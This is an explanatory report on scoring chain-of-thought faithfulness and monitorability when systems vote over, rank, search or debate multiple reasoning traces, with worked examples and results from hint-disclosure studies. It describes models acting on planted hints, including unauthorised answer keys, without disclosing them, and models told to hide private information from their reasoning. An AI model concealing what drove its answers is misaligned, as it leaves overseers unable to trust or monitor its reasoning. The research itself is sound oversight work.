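# Measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness under best-of-n, voting, tree search and multi-agent aggregation

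## What are faithful reasoning and inference-time techniques?

Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how accurately a language model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. It matters because people read that reasoning to check the model's work and watch for unwanted behaviour. Most ways of measuring it assume that one piece of reasoning leads to one answer. However, many systems generate several pieces of reasoning for the same question, then vote over them, rank them, search through them or pass them to another model. These methods are called inference-time (or test-time) techniques because they use extra computation while the model is answering, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

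### Chain of thought, faithfulness and plausibility

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in natural language that lead to the final output. In one of their examples, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the problem is to find how many he has now. The chain of thought is that Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues obtained such chains by placing a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. A trace is one sampled chain of thought together with its final answer.

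Chain-of-thought prompting was meant to improve performance on hard problems. Wei and colleagues also described the chain of thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached its answer. They added that fully explaining the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating the two as the same. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge assumes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

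Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines follow from the definition. Human ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because raters do not know how the model works (if they did, they would not need the explanation). A test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers to the questions, since a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation loses information by simplifying the process it describes, so somebody looking for a discrepancy will find one, and nearly every method would fail a yes-or-no standard.

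Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied this definition to chains of thought in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still uses it and describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem.

Correctness is also separate from faithfulness, because a model can reach the right answer and misdescribe how it did so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's Claude models, in which the model correctly answers 95 when given 36 + 59. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This explanation came after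 the answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought, but it shows that a plausible explanation of a correct answer can describe a different method from the one researchers find.

A reasoning trace can also be faithful but wrong. Suppose a model asked for 17 × 6 writes that 10 × 6 = 60, that 7 × 6 = 48, and that the total is 108. The second product should be 42 and the answer 102. If that error produced the 108, so that correcting it in the text would have changed the final answer, the trace is faithful, and a reader can use it to find where and why the model went wrong.

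*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, would not count that trace as faithful, because it requires faithful reasoning to be procedurally correct as well as true to the model's decision process, and the multiplication is wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues are concerned with whether professionals in medicine or law can rely on a chain of thought, and correct steps matter for that purpose. This report uses Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower definition, which requires only that the reasoning be true to the model's decision process. It is more useful for measurement because a score that combines both conditions cannot show which one a trace failed.

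### Four ways of combining traces

A combining rule is the procedure that turns many traces into one answer. There are four main families, and real systems often mix them.

Majority voting over samples is also known as self-consistency, the name that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave it. The system puts one question to one model several times, with some randomness in the sampling so that the traces differ. It extracts the final answer from each trace, counts the answers and returns the most frequent. For *m* traces with answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the rule is

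$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ equals 1 if trace *i* ended in answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The reasoning text is absent from the formula and counts only through the answer it leads to. Wang and colleagues' rationale was that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to agree on an answer more than incorrect ones do. The rule needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters.

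Best-of-n begins in the same way, with *n* independent traces, but then a scorer ranks them and the system returns the trace at the top. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) the scorer was a verifier, a model that reads a problem and a candidate solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. The system sampled 100 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. The verifier had learned from solutions labelled only by whether they reached the right final answer, so its score is a forecast of correctness. Nothing in that training concerns whether the text reflects the computation behind it. A common variant, which Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, used in their experiments, adds up the scores of all traces that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

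$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

with $s_i$ the score of trace *i*. If every score were 1, this would be a majority vote.

In tree search, the system judges reasoning before it is complete. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes several first equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each partial solution as sure, maybe or impossible. In the breadth-first version, the search controller, an ordinary program, keeps the best five and repeats the cycle until a path ends in 24 (here by 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24). A depth-first version follows the most promising branch until it finishes or looks hopeless, then backs up and tries another. Snell and colleagues used a separate scorer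 instead of the model's own ratings. Their beam search samples *N* first steps, keeps the best-scoring *N/M*, samples *M* continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. A lookahead version runs each candidate a few steps further before scoring it. All of these methods discard many alternatives before reaching the final path.

In multi-agent aggregation, several model instances work on the same question, and their outputs affect one another or pass to another model. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) describes the best-known form. Each agent answers separately, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and revises its response. After several rounds, the agents should agree on an answer, but they may not. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) formally defines the output of a debate as the set of last-round responses,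 which another rule must then combine. Other systems leave out the discussion, such as AggAgent, which is described in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on agents that search for evidence. In AggAgent, an additional agent inspects the finished runs and synthesises a final answer. *TRACE*'s own method is closer to best-of-n because it returns one of the existing runs, but a run's score can depend on evidence that the other runs found.

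All four techniques differ from lengthening a single trace. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a simple form of lengthening, in which the system appends a cue such as "Wait" when the model is about to stop, and the model continues reasoning. However long the result, it is still one text with the answer at the end. The model may explore three approaches and abandon two, but the abandoned attempts stay in the text, where the model can draw on them and a reader can see them, whereas independent samples have no access to each other. The distinction is not always clear. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its own answers in sequence, with each attempt conditioned on the earlier ones, which looks like lengthening. But a later revision can spoil a correct answer, so they applied a vote or a verifier to the whole sequence, and the answer returned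 was not necessarily the last. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) accordingly uses three categories, parallel, sequential and hybrid, and puts tree search in the hybrid one.

### One question, five traces

The traces and scores in the following example are illustrative and do not come from a real model. A model is asked what a 50-euro coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20% and then takes 20% off the new price. The options are (A) 46 euros, (B) 48 euros, (C) 50 euros, (D) 52 euros and (E) 60 euros, and the correct answer is B. The model answers five times, and a scorer rates each trace from 0 to 1, once after the first step and once at the end.

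| Trace | First step | Remaining steps | Answer | First-step score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 20% rise takes 50 to 60. | 20% of 60 is 12, and 60 − 12 = 48. | B | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | The changes multiply the price by 1.2 and then by 0.8. | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and 0.96 × 50 = 48. | B | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | A rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. | The price is back at 50. | C | 0.60 | 0.90 |
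| 4 | 20% of 50 is 10, so the price rises to 60. | Taking the 10 off again leaves 50. | C | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Try a price of 100, which rises to 120. | 20% of 120 is 24, which leaves 96. The coat loses 4% and costs 48. | B | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A majority vote returns B, by three to two. Best-of-n returns C because the scorer gives its highest score, 0.90, to trace 3, which is short and mistaken. Score-weighted voting returns B, with a total of 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 = 2.10 against 0.90 + 0.40 = 1.30 for C.

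In tree search, the five first steps form the first layer of a tree. If the controller keeps two, it keeps those of traces 1 and 4, which score 0.70 and 0.65. If both then continue as in the table, trace 1 wins by 0.80 to 0.40 and the answer is B. The controller discards trace 3, the winner under best-of-n, after its first step.

The table does not determine what multi-agent aggregation would return. In a debate, the agents that wrote traces 3 and 4 might change their answer to B after seeing from trace 1 that the discount applies to 60 euros, or the other three might adopt trace 3's answer because of its confident wording. An aggregating model that reads all five traces could write a new solution, using the multiplication from trace 2 and the total from trace 1.

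Voting, weighted scoring and tree search all give B here, but in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. That assumption is about a model's predictions as a whole, so agreement on a single coat does not show that two systems work alike. Suppose each of the three systems shows its user trace 1 as the published explanation, the reasoning text that accompanies the final answer. The arithmetic in trace 1 may well be why that one model call produced B (trace-level faithfulness), but the trace does not mention the votes, totals or pruning that made B the whole system's answer (system-level faithfulness).

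### Why the question arose

Methods for combining traces are older than the usual metrics for chain-of-thought faithfulness. The verifier work dates from 2021 and self-consistency from 2022, while Lanham and colleagues published their tests in 2023. Those tests nevertheless measured each trace separately, with no voting or ranking. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers sampled 100 traces, altered each one, and compared the resulting answer with the original answer from the same trace. This was a reasonable way to find out whether a model uses the reasoning it writes, which was their aim.

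By 2025, developers were using enough additional computation per answer for funders to take an interest. On 13 March of that year, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports scientific research, opened a call for proposals titled *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), offering up to 500,000 US dollars for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants were asked to identify the most critical technical safety problem or opportunity arising from inference-time compute and explain how they would address it. The illustrative examples included how to evaluate whether, and to what extent, models' chains of thought remain faithful and monitorable (usable by a reader who wants to detect particular behaviour) as the models make use of large-scale reinforcement learning and more computation at inference. They also included how faithfulness varies with the prompt or context,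 and whether greater faithfulness leads to greater safety in practice.

The models named in the call, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are reasoning models, and its description of the field mentions trained chains of thought and recursive refinement. The call does not name voting or best-of-n, or address whether a metric designed for a single trace remains valid when a system combines several traces.

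## How is the faithfulness of a single trace scored?

Researchers cannot yet compare a trace line by line with the computation inside a model. Each existing metric therefore tests for something that should be true of a faithful trace, such as that changing the text changes the answer, or that the text mentions a hint that swayed the model. Lanham and colleagues listed the lack of a separate way to observe the model's reasoning as a key limitation of their own tests, and it limits all the scores below. The scores fall into several families, and one trace can do well on some and badly on others. The worked examples use invented numbers.

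### Dependence scores

A dependence score measures how much the answer changes when a researcher cuts, corrupts or replaces the reasoning text. Later metrics still build on four tests by Lanham and colleagues, although their results are dated because they come from a 175-billion-parameter model from 2023. Two of the tests check for post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is settled.

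In early answering, the researcher cuts the trace after each sentence and asks the model to answer from what remains. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, the later sentences probably did not decide it. Let $m_n(x)$ be the share of *n*-sentence traces that already lead to their final answer when the model sees a fraction *x* of the text. Plotting $m_n(x)$ gives a curve, and the area over the curve (AOC) is

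$$\mathrm{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \left(1 - \int_0^1 m_n(x)\,dx\right),$$

where $w_n$ is the share of traces that have *n* sentences. A value of 0 means that the text never altered the answer. Suppose all the traces have four sentences, and the share that matches the final answer is 40% with no text, then 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% as the sentences return. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.675, so the AOC is 0.325.

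Lanham and colleagues found that the AOC varied widely between tasks. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and 0.02 on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions that the model answered with 96% accuracy with or without a chain of thought. The AOC did not track the gain in accuracy from reasoning. On LogiQA, a logic test, reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the AOC of 0.26 was the second highest of the eight tasks, so a model can evidently use its reasoning without benefiting from it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. However, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) argues that such comparisons need normalising because weak models favour particular answer options.

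In the added-mistakes test, another model rewrites one sentence of the trace to contain an error, and the original model continues from there and answers. In one of Lanham and colleagues' questions, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and answered 4.67% instead of its original 7.2%. If 100 traces receive an error at the same point and 21 then end in a different answer, the dependence at that point is 0.21. Repeating this for each sentence gives a curve and an AOC as before. The AOC ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA, with almost the same ranking of tasks as early answering.

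Filler tokens replace the whole trace with dots. Lanham and colleagues used them to find out whether a model benefits merely from having more text to process before it answers, in which case it might be doing useful work that the trace does not show. They tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest trace and found no gain in accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, turned the idea into a score for a single trace, using just three dots:

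$$F_{\text{filler}} = \mathbb{1}\big(a(q, \ldots) \neq a(q, c)\big).$$

Here $a(q, c)$ is the model's answer to question $q$ after trace $c$, and $a(q, \ldots)$ is its answer when dots replace the trace. The score is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer changes for 15 of 50 traces, the average score is 0.30.

Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a trace carries information that a human reader would miss. A model without access to the question rewords the beginning of the trace, and the original model continues from the new version. The score is the accuracy with the original text minus the accuracy with the paraphrase, so accuracies of 71% and 70% give a score of one percentage point. A small difference is reassuring, whereas in the other three tests an unchanged answer is evidence against the trace's faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues found nearly the same accuracy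 on almost all tasks, which suggests that the model was not using a hidden code.

In the added-mistakes test, the answer may stay the same because the model ignored its reasoning text or because it noticed the error and corrected it, and the score is the same in both cases. A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the text affected the answer. The model may also have relied on something the text leaves out.

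### Disclosure scores

A disclosure score measures how often the reasoning mentions a factor known to have influenced the answer. Researchers plant the factor themselves, so they can check whether it changed the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models' answers even though the chains of thought never mentioned them.

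Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. In their main results, as reported in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young applied the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models.

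Young gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. The hint might be the opinion of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, or an answer key in the question's metadata. Others described what an automated grader expected, offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access, or simply moved the wrong option to the top of the list. A trace counted as influenced if the model changed its answer and the new answer was the hinted one. A judge, usually another language model, then decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint:

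$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced traces that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{influenced traces}}.$$

Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 12 of those 30 traces acknowledge the hint. The disclosure rate is 12/30, or 40%. It excludes the 70 traces whose answers did not switch, because in those cases there was no influence to disclose.

Some of those 30 switches may be chance, since a model that samples its text can change its answer when nothing in the prompt has changed. Chen and colleagues corrected for this, and the idea behind such a correction is simple. With *k* answer options, let *p* be the share of answers that switch to the hinted option and *r* the share that switch to any option that is neither the hinted nor the original one. There are *k* − 2 such options. If chance switches spread evenly, about $r/(k-2)$ of the answers reached the hinted option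 by chance, so the share of hinted switches that the hint really caused is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{r}{(k-2)\,p}.$$

Suppose the example has four options, and 6 of the 100 answers switch to either of the two unhinted alternatives. That suggests three chance switches per option, so the hint caused about 27 of the 30 switches to the hinted option. Dividing the raw rate by α = 0.9 raises it from 40% to 44%. This assumes that traces which switched by chance do not acknowledge the hint. Young instead limited chance switches by setting the sampling randomness to zero, and counted every switch to the hinted option as influenced.

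Young's rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The table shows five of the 12 models, scored by two different judges and by a keyword count on two parts of the output.

| Model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords then three judges | Keyword in reasoning | Keyword in final response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
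| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The choice of judge changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the combined method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. The combined method accepts any trace that contains certain keywords, while Sonnet judged whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that mentions the professor but claims to agree on independent grounds could therefore pass the combined method and fail under Sonnet. Acknowledgement rates also vary with the type of hint. Under Sonnet, the rate was 79.4% for the unauthorised answer key but only 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports a rate of 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues report 39%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit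 hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Acknowledgement rates are therefore hard to compare across studies unless the hints and the judge are the same.

The last two columns are cruder because they only count keywords, but they matter for any system that shows users less than the full trace. GPT-OSS-120B used a relevant keyword in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final responses, so a reader who saw only the response would learn nothing about the hint, even when the trace had disclosed it.

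### Can a trace be faithful without naming the hint?

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, gives an example of an undisclosed hint. The question asks for the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the metadata suggests a wrong answer. One model sets up the correct product, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but reports the hinted answer, 0.24609375, instead of the correct value, 0.234375. A second model, trained with the paper's method, works out the correct value, writes that the metadata suggests a different one, and then also gives the hinted answer. Only the second model would count as disclosing the hint.

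Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a trace unfaithful just because it omits the hint. Many influences shape a model's computation, and a short text has to leave most of them out, so the trace could be incomplete but still true to the model's reasoning in what it includes. On three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b), the hint test classified at least 80% of the traces influenced by the hint as unfaithful. Yet the models were using some of these traces, because replacing them with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model and hint.

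They also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. Suppose that *n* sampled traces switch to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* traces drawn from the *n* mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If 2 of 10 traces mention the hint, the chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is 0.2 for one trace and 1 − 56/252 = 0.78 for five. With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b came close to 0.9 at 16 traces, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. More samples made little difference when the hint was in the metadata or in visual markers. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the steep rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, because more samples would not help if a model never disclosed the hint.

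The rise supports a narrower conclusion, because Faithful@*k* goes up with *k* whenever any of the traces mentions the hint, while the traces that do not mention it are no more informative than before. Someone who sees one trace out of 16 gains nothing from a disclosure in another. Causal mediation analysis gives more direct evidence. It separates a hint's effect through the reasoning text from its effect by other routes, and Zaman and Srivastava found that hints could act through traces that never named them. The false product in the coin example may be a case of this, since the text shows the error but not its cause.

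Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. That seems right about the meaning of "faithful", but disclosure scores still have a clear use. A reader who needs to know whether a model relied on a leaked answer key cannot learn this from a trace that omits the key, even if the rest of the trace is accurate.

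### Unlearning the content of a step

The scores so far change the prompt or the reasoning text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues changed the model's weights, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025). As Zaman and Srivastava describe the method, it takes one step of the trace and trains the model until it has unlearned that step, with a penalty that keeps its other behaviour close to the original. It then asks the question again, this time without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the step counts as faithful, and a trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps does:

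$$F_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{1}\big(\text{there is a step } i \text{ with } M^{(i)}(q) \neq M(q)\big),$$

where $M(q)$ is the original model's direct answer and $M^{(i)}(q)$ is the answer of the model that has unlearned step *i*. Take trace 1 from the coat example and divide it into three steps: the price rises to 60, 20% of 60 is 12, and 60 − 12 is 48. If unlearning the second step changes the direct answer from B to C, and unlearning either of the others has no effect, the trace scores 1 because one of its three steps passed.

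The unlearning test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, so it leaves out questions that the model can answer only by reasoning in writing. It checks whether the trace matches knowledge stored in the weights, which may differ from whether the model used the text. In Zaman and Srivastava's results, gemma-3-4b did comparatively well on the filler test and badly on the unlearning test. Among the Llama-3.2-3B traces that failed the hint test and could be tested by unlearning, at least half passed the unlearning test.

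The "at least one step" rule makes it easier for long traces to pass. If each round of training had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer for unrelated reasons, a 20-step trace with no faithful steps would pass 64% of the time. Reporting the share of steps that pass would avoid this.

### Predicting the model's answers to related questions

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do next, a property researchers call simulatability. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for training models to be consistent across related inputs. It includes faithful explanation in a wider class of goals that require a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour. In one of its examples, a model predicts that it would refuse one request but accept another. Anyone can check this prediction by making both requests.

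The score below is a construction from that definition and has no published values behind it. A predictor, either a person or another model, guesses the model's answers to *N* related questions, first without seeing the explanation and then after reading it. If $b_j$ is the model's actual answer to related question *j*, and $g_j^{\text{without}}$ and $g_j^{\text{with}}$ are the two guesses, the gain is

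$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbb{1}(g_j^{\text{with}} = b_j) - \mathbb{1}(g_j^{\text{without}} = b_j)\Big].$$

Trace 3 in the coat example claimed that a rise and a cut of the same percentage cancel out. A predictor who reads this should expect the model to answer 80 euros if an 80-euro coat goes up by 30% and then down by 30%. Suppose the predictor correctly guesses the model's answers to 9 of 10 such questions after reading trace 3, and to 5 of 10 before. The gain is 0.4, even though trace 3's reasoning is mistaken. The score compares the guesses with the model's answers, not the correct ones, so it follows Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against judging faithfulness by correctness.

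Sampling limits this score because the model may take a different approach each time. In the coat example, the same model used the cancelling rule in one trace and worked out the new price in another. An explanation could describe one trace perfectly and still fail to predict the next. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that an explanation can be good enough to reproduce the model's answer even if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt.

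### Legibility, coverage and monitorability

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. They instead measure two conditions for monitorability, where monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour. The first condition is legibility, which is whether a person can follow the text. The second is coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same output.

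A language model rates each trace from 0 to 4 on both. For legibility, 0 means gibberish or a different language from the prompt, and 4 means that everything is easy to follow. For coverage, 0 means that none of the necessary steps are present, and 4 means that all of them are. The score for a set of *N* traces with ratings $r_i$ is

$$\text{score} = \frac{100\%}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

If 45 of 50 traces get a 4 and the other five get a 3, the score is 97.5%. Emmons and colleagues checked the rater by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and deleting paragraphs or important steps lowered the coverage score.

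Emmons and colleagues tested five models, and all scored above 95% on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage, at 99.4%, and Qwen3 235B the lowest, at 95.3%. With scores this close to the maximum, the measures are better suited to detecting a decline in later models than to distinguishing between the current ones. The tests used only difficult tasks, because a model is more likely to need written reasoning for them, and excluded wrong answers so that confusion on hard problems would not lower the score. A test of faithfulness would have to include wrong answers, but Emmons and colleagues state clearly that they are not measuring faithfulness. A clear and complete justification that the model invented after settling on its answer could receive full marks.

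A more direct way to measure monitorability is to give a monitor the traces and count its mistakes. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, use a score called g-mean², which they take from Guan and colleagues (2025):

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. Suppose a hint affected 40 of 100 runs. If the monitor flags 30 of those 40 and wrongly flags 6 of the other 60, the score is TPR × TNR = 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. A monitor that flagged every run would score 1 × 0 = 0. One that flagged none would also score 0, even though it would be right about 60 of the 100 runs.

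Xiong and colleagues applied the score mainly to planted hints, and included a test only if its intervention changed the model's output in at least 5% of cases. They followed two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The best average scores, 0.639 and 0.566, both came from models that had a final round of training on following instructions. If a monitor were equally accurate on both kinds of case, a score of 0.64 would mean it was right about 80% of the time.

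Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to models relying more on their reasoning. A trace can therefore become more useful to a monitor even if the answer depends on it no more than before, and a dependence score would miss that improvement. The monitor's score also depends on the monitor as much as on the trace, since a better monitor might catch what this one overlooked.

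### The semantic reasoning graph

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the logic of a trace with the way the model uses it throughout, which none of the scores above do. It breaks the trace into steps and identifies, for each step, which earlier steps a reader would need to derive it and which earlier steps change the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that step.

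A language model reads the trace and draws the graph. For each step $A_i$, it picks a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the question *q*, is enough to derive $A_i$. This set is the step's semantic support, $\sigma(A_i)$. The support of the final answer *Y*, $\sigma(Y)$, is defined the same way. Steps that lead to the answer through a chain of supports are called answer-reaching, and all others are off-path.

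The total dependence *D* is the amount of information that earlier steps provide about later ones and about the answer, once the question is known. In terms of mutual information *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another,

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_i;\, A_1,\dots,A_{i-1} \mid q) + I(Y;\, A_1,\dots,A_n \mid q).$$

Liu and colleagues divide this total by starting from the full history and removing the model's access to earlier steps in four stages. First, off-path steps lose access to all earlier steps outside their semantic support. Second, answer-reaching steps and the answer lose access to all earlier steps outside theirs. Third, off-path steps lose access to their support as well. Fourth, answer-reaching steps and the answer lose access to theirs. The information lost at each stage is one cell of this table.

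| | Answer-reaching steps and the answer | Off-path steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond semantic support | $D_{1,\text{ans}}$ | $D_{1,\text{off}}$ | $D_1$ |
| Within semantic support | $D_{2,\text{ans}}$ | $D_{2,\text{off}}$ | $D_2$ |
| Total | $D_{\text{ans}}$ | $D_{\text{off}}$ | $D$ |

These quantities are averages over all the traces a model might write. To score one actual trace, Liu and colleagues compare the model's next-word probabilities under three conditions: with the full history, with only the semantic support, and with neither. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For step $a_i$, made up of tokens (words or parts of words) $a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}, \dots$, the two parts are

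$$D_{1,i} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, a_{<i}, a_{i,<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma(a_i), a_{i,<t})\big),$$

$$D_{2,i} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, \sigma(a_i), a_{i,<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, a_{i,<t})\big).$$

Here $a_{<i}$ stands for all earlier steps and $a_{i,<t}$ for the part of the current step that comes before token *t*. The answer has the same two parts. Adding up the contributions of all the steps and the answer gives the totals in the table for this trace, and two scores:

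$$\text{Unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}, \qquad \text{Inefficiency} = \frac{D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{ans}} + D_{\text{off}}}.$$

Each step and the answer also have their own unfaithfulness scores, $D_1/(D_1 + D_2)$, using that item's $D_1$ and $D_2$.

Take a version of the coat problem in which the model adds an aside about option E. Suppose its final answer is a single letter and only B and E have any real probability. With the full history, the model gives B a probability of 0.8. With only the two steps needed to derive the answer, it gives B 0.9, because the aside is no longer there to draw it towards E. With neither, it gives B 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the answer's two parts are

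$$D_{1,Y} = 0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.044, \qquad D_{2,Y} = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.368.$$

The values for the other steps in this table are assumed.

| Step | Semantic support | Reaches the answer? | Beyond support | Within support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A 20% rise takes 50 to 60. | Question only | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The 20% cut is therefore 12 euros. | Step 1 | Yes | 0 | 0.500 |
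| 3. The new price, before the cut, is also option E. | Step 1 | No | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Answer: B | Steps 1 and 2 | Yes | 0.044 | 0.368 |

The total is 1.162. Unfaithfulness is (0.050 + 0.044)/1.162, or 8%, and inefficiency is (0.050 + 0.200)/1.162, or 22%. For the answer alone, unfaithfulness is 0.044/0.412, or 11%. The aside adds to both scores for the whole trace because the model used earlier text to write it, and it then influenced the answer.

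To test the scores, Liu and colleagues gave a model private information and told it not to acknowledge that information in its reasoning. In one condition, the prompt contained the model's earlier answer and a claim that an expert thought it was correct. In another, the prompt contained an outline of the model's earlier reasoning. The table shows unfaithfulness for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on two mathematics benchmarks and on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts.

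| Benchmark | Score | Original prompt | Hidden answer | Hidden outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.14% | 5.01% | 3.40% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.65% | 17.24% | 18.92% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.93% | 6.21% | 4.04% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.69% | 19.61% | 20.51% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.45% | 7.73% | 6.08% |
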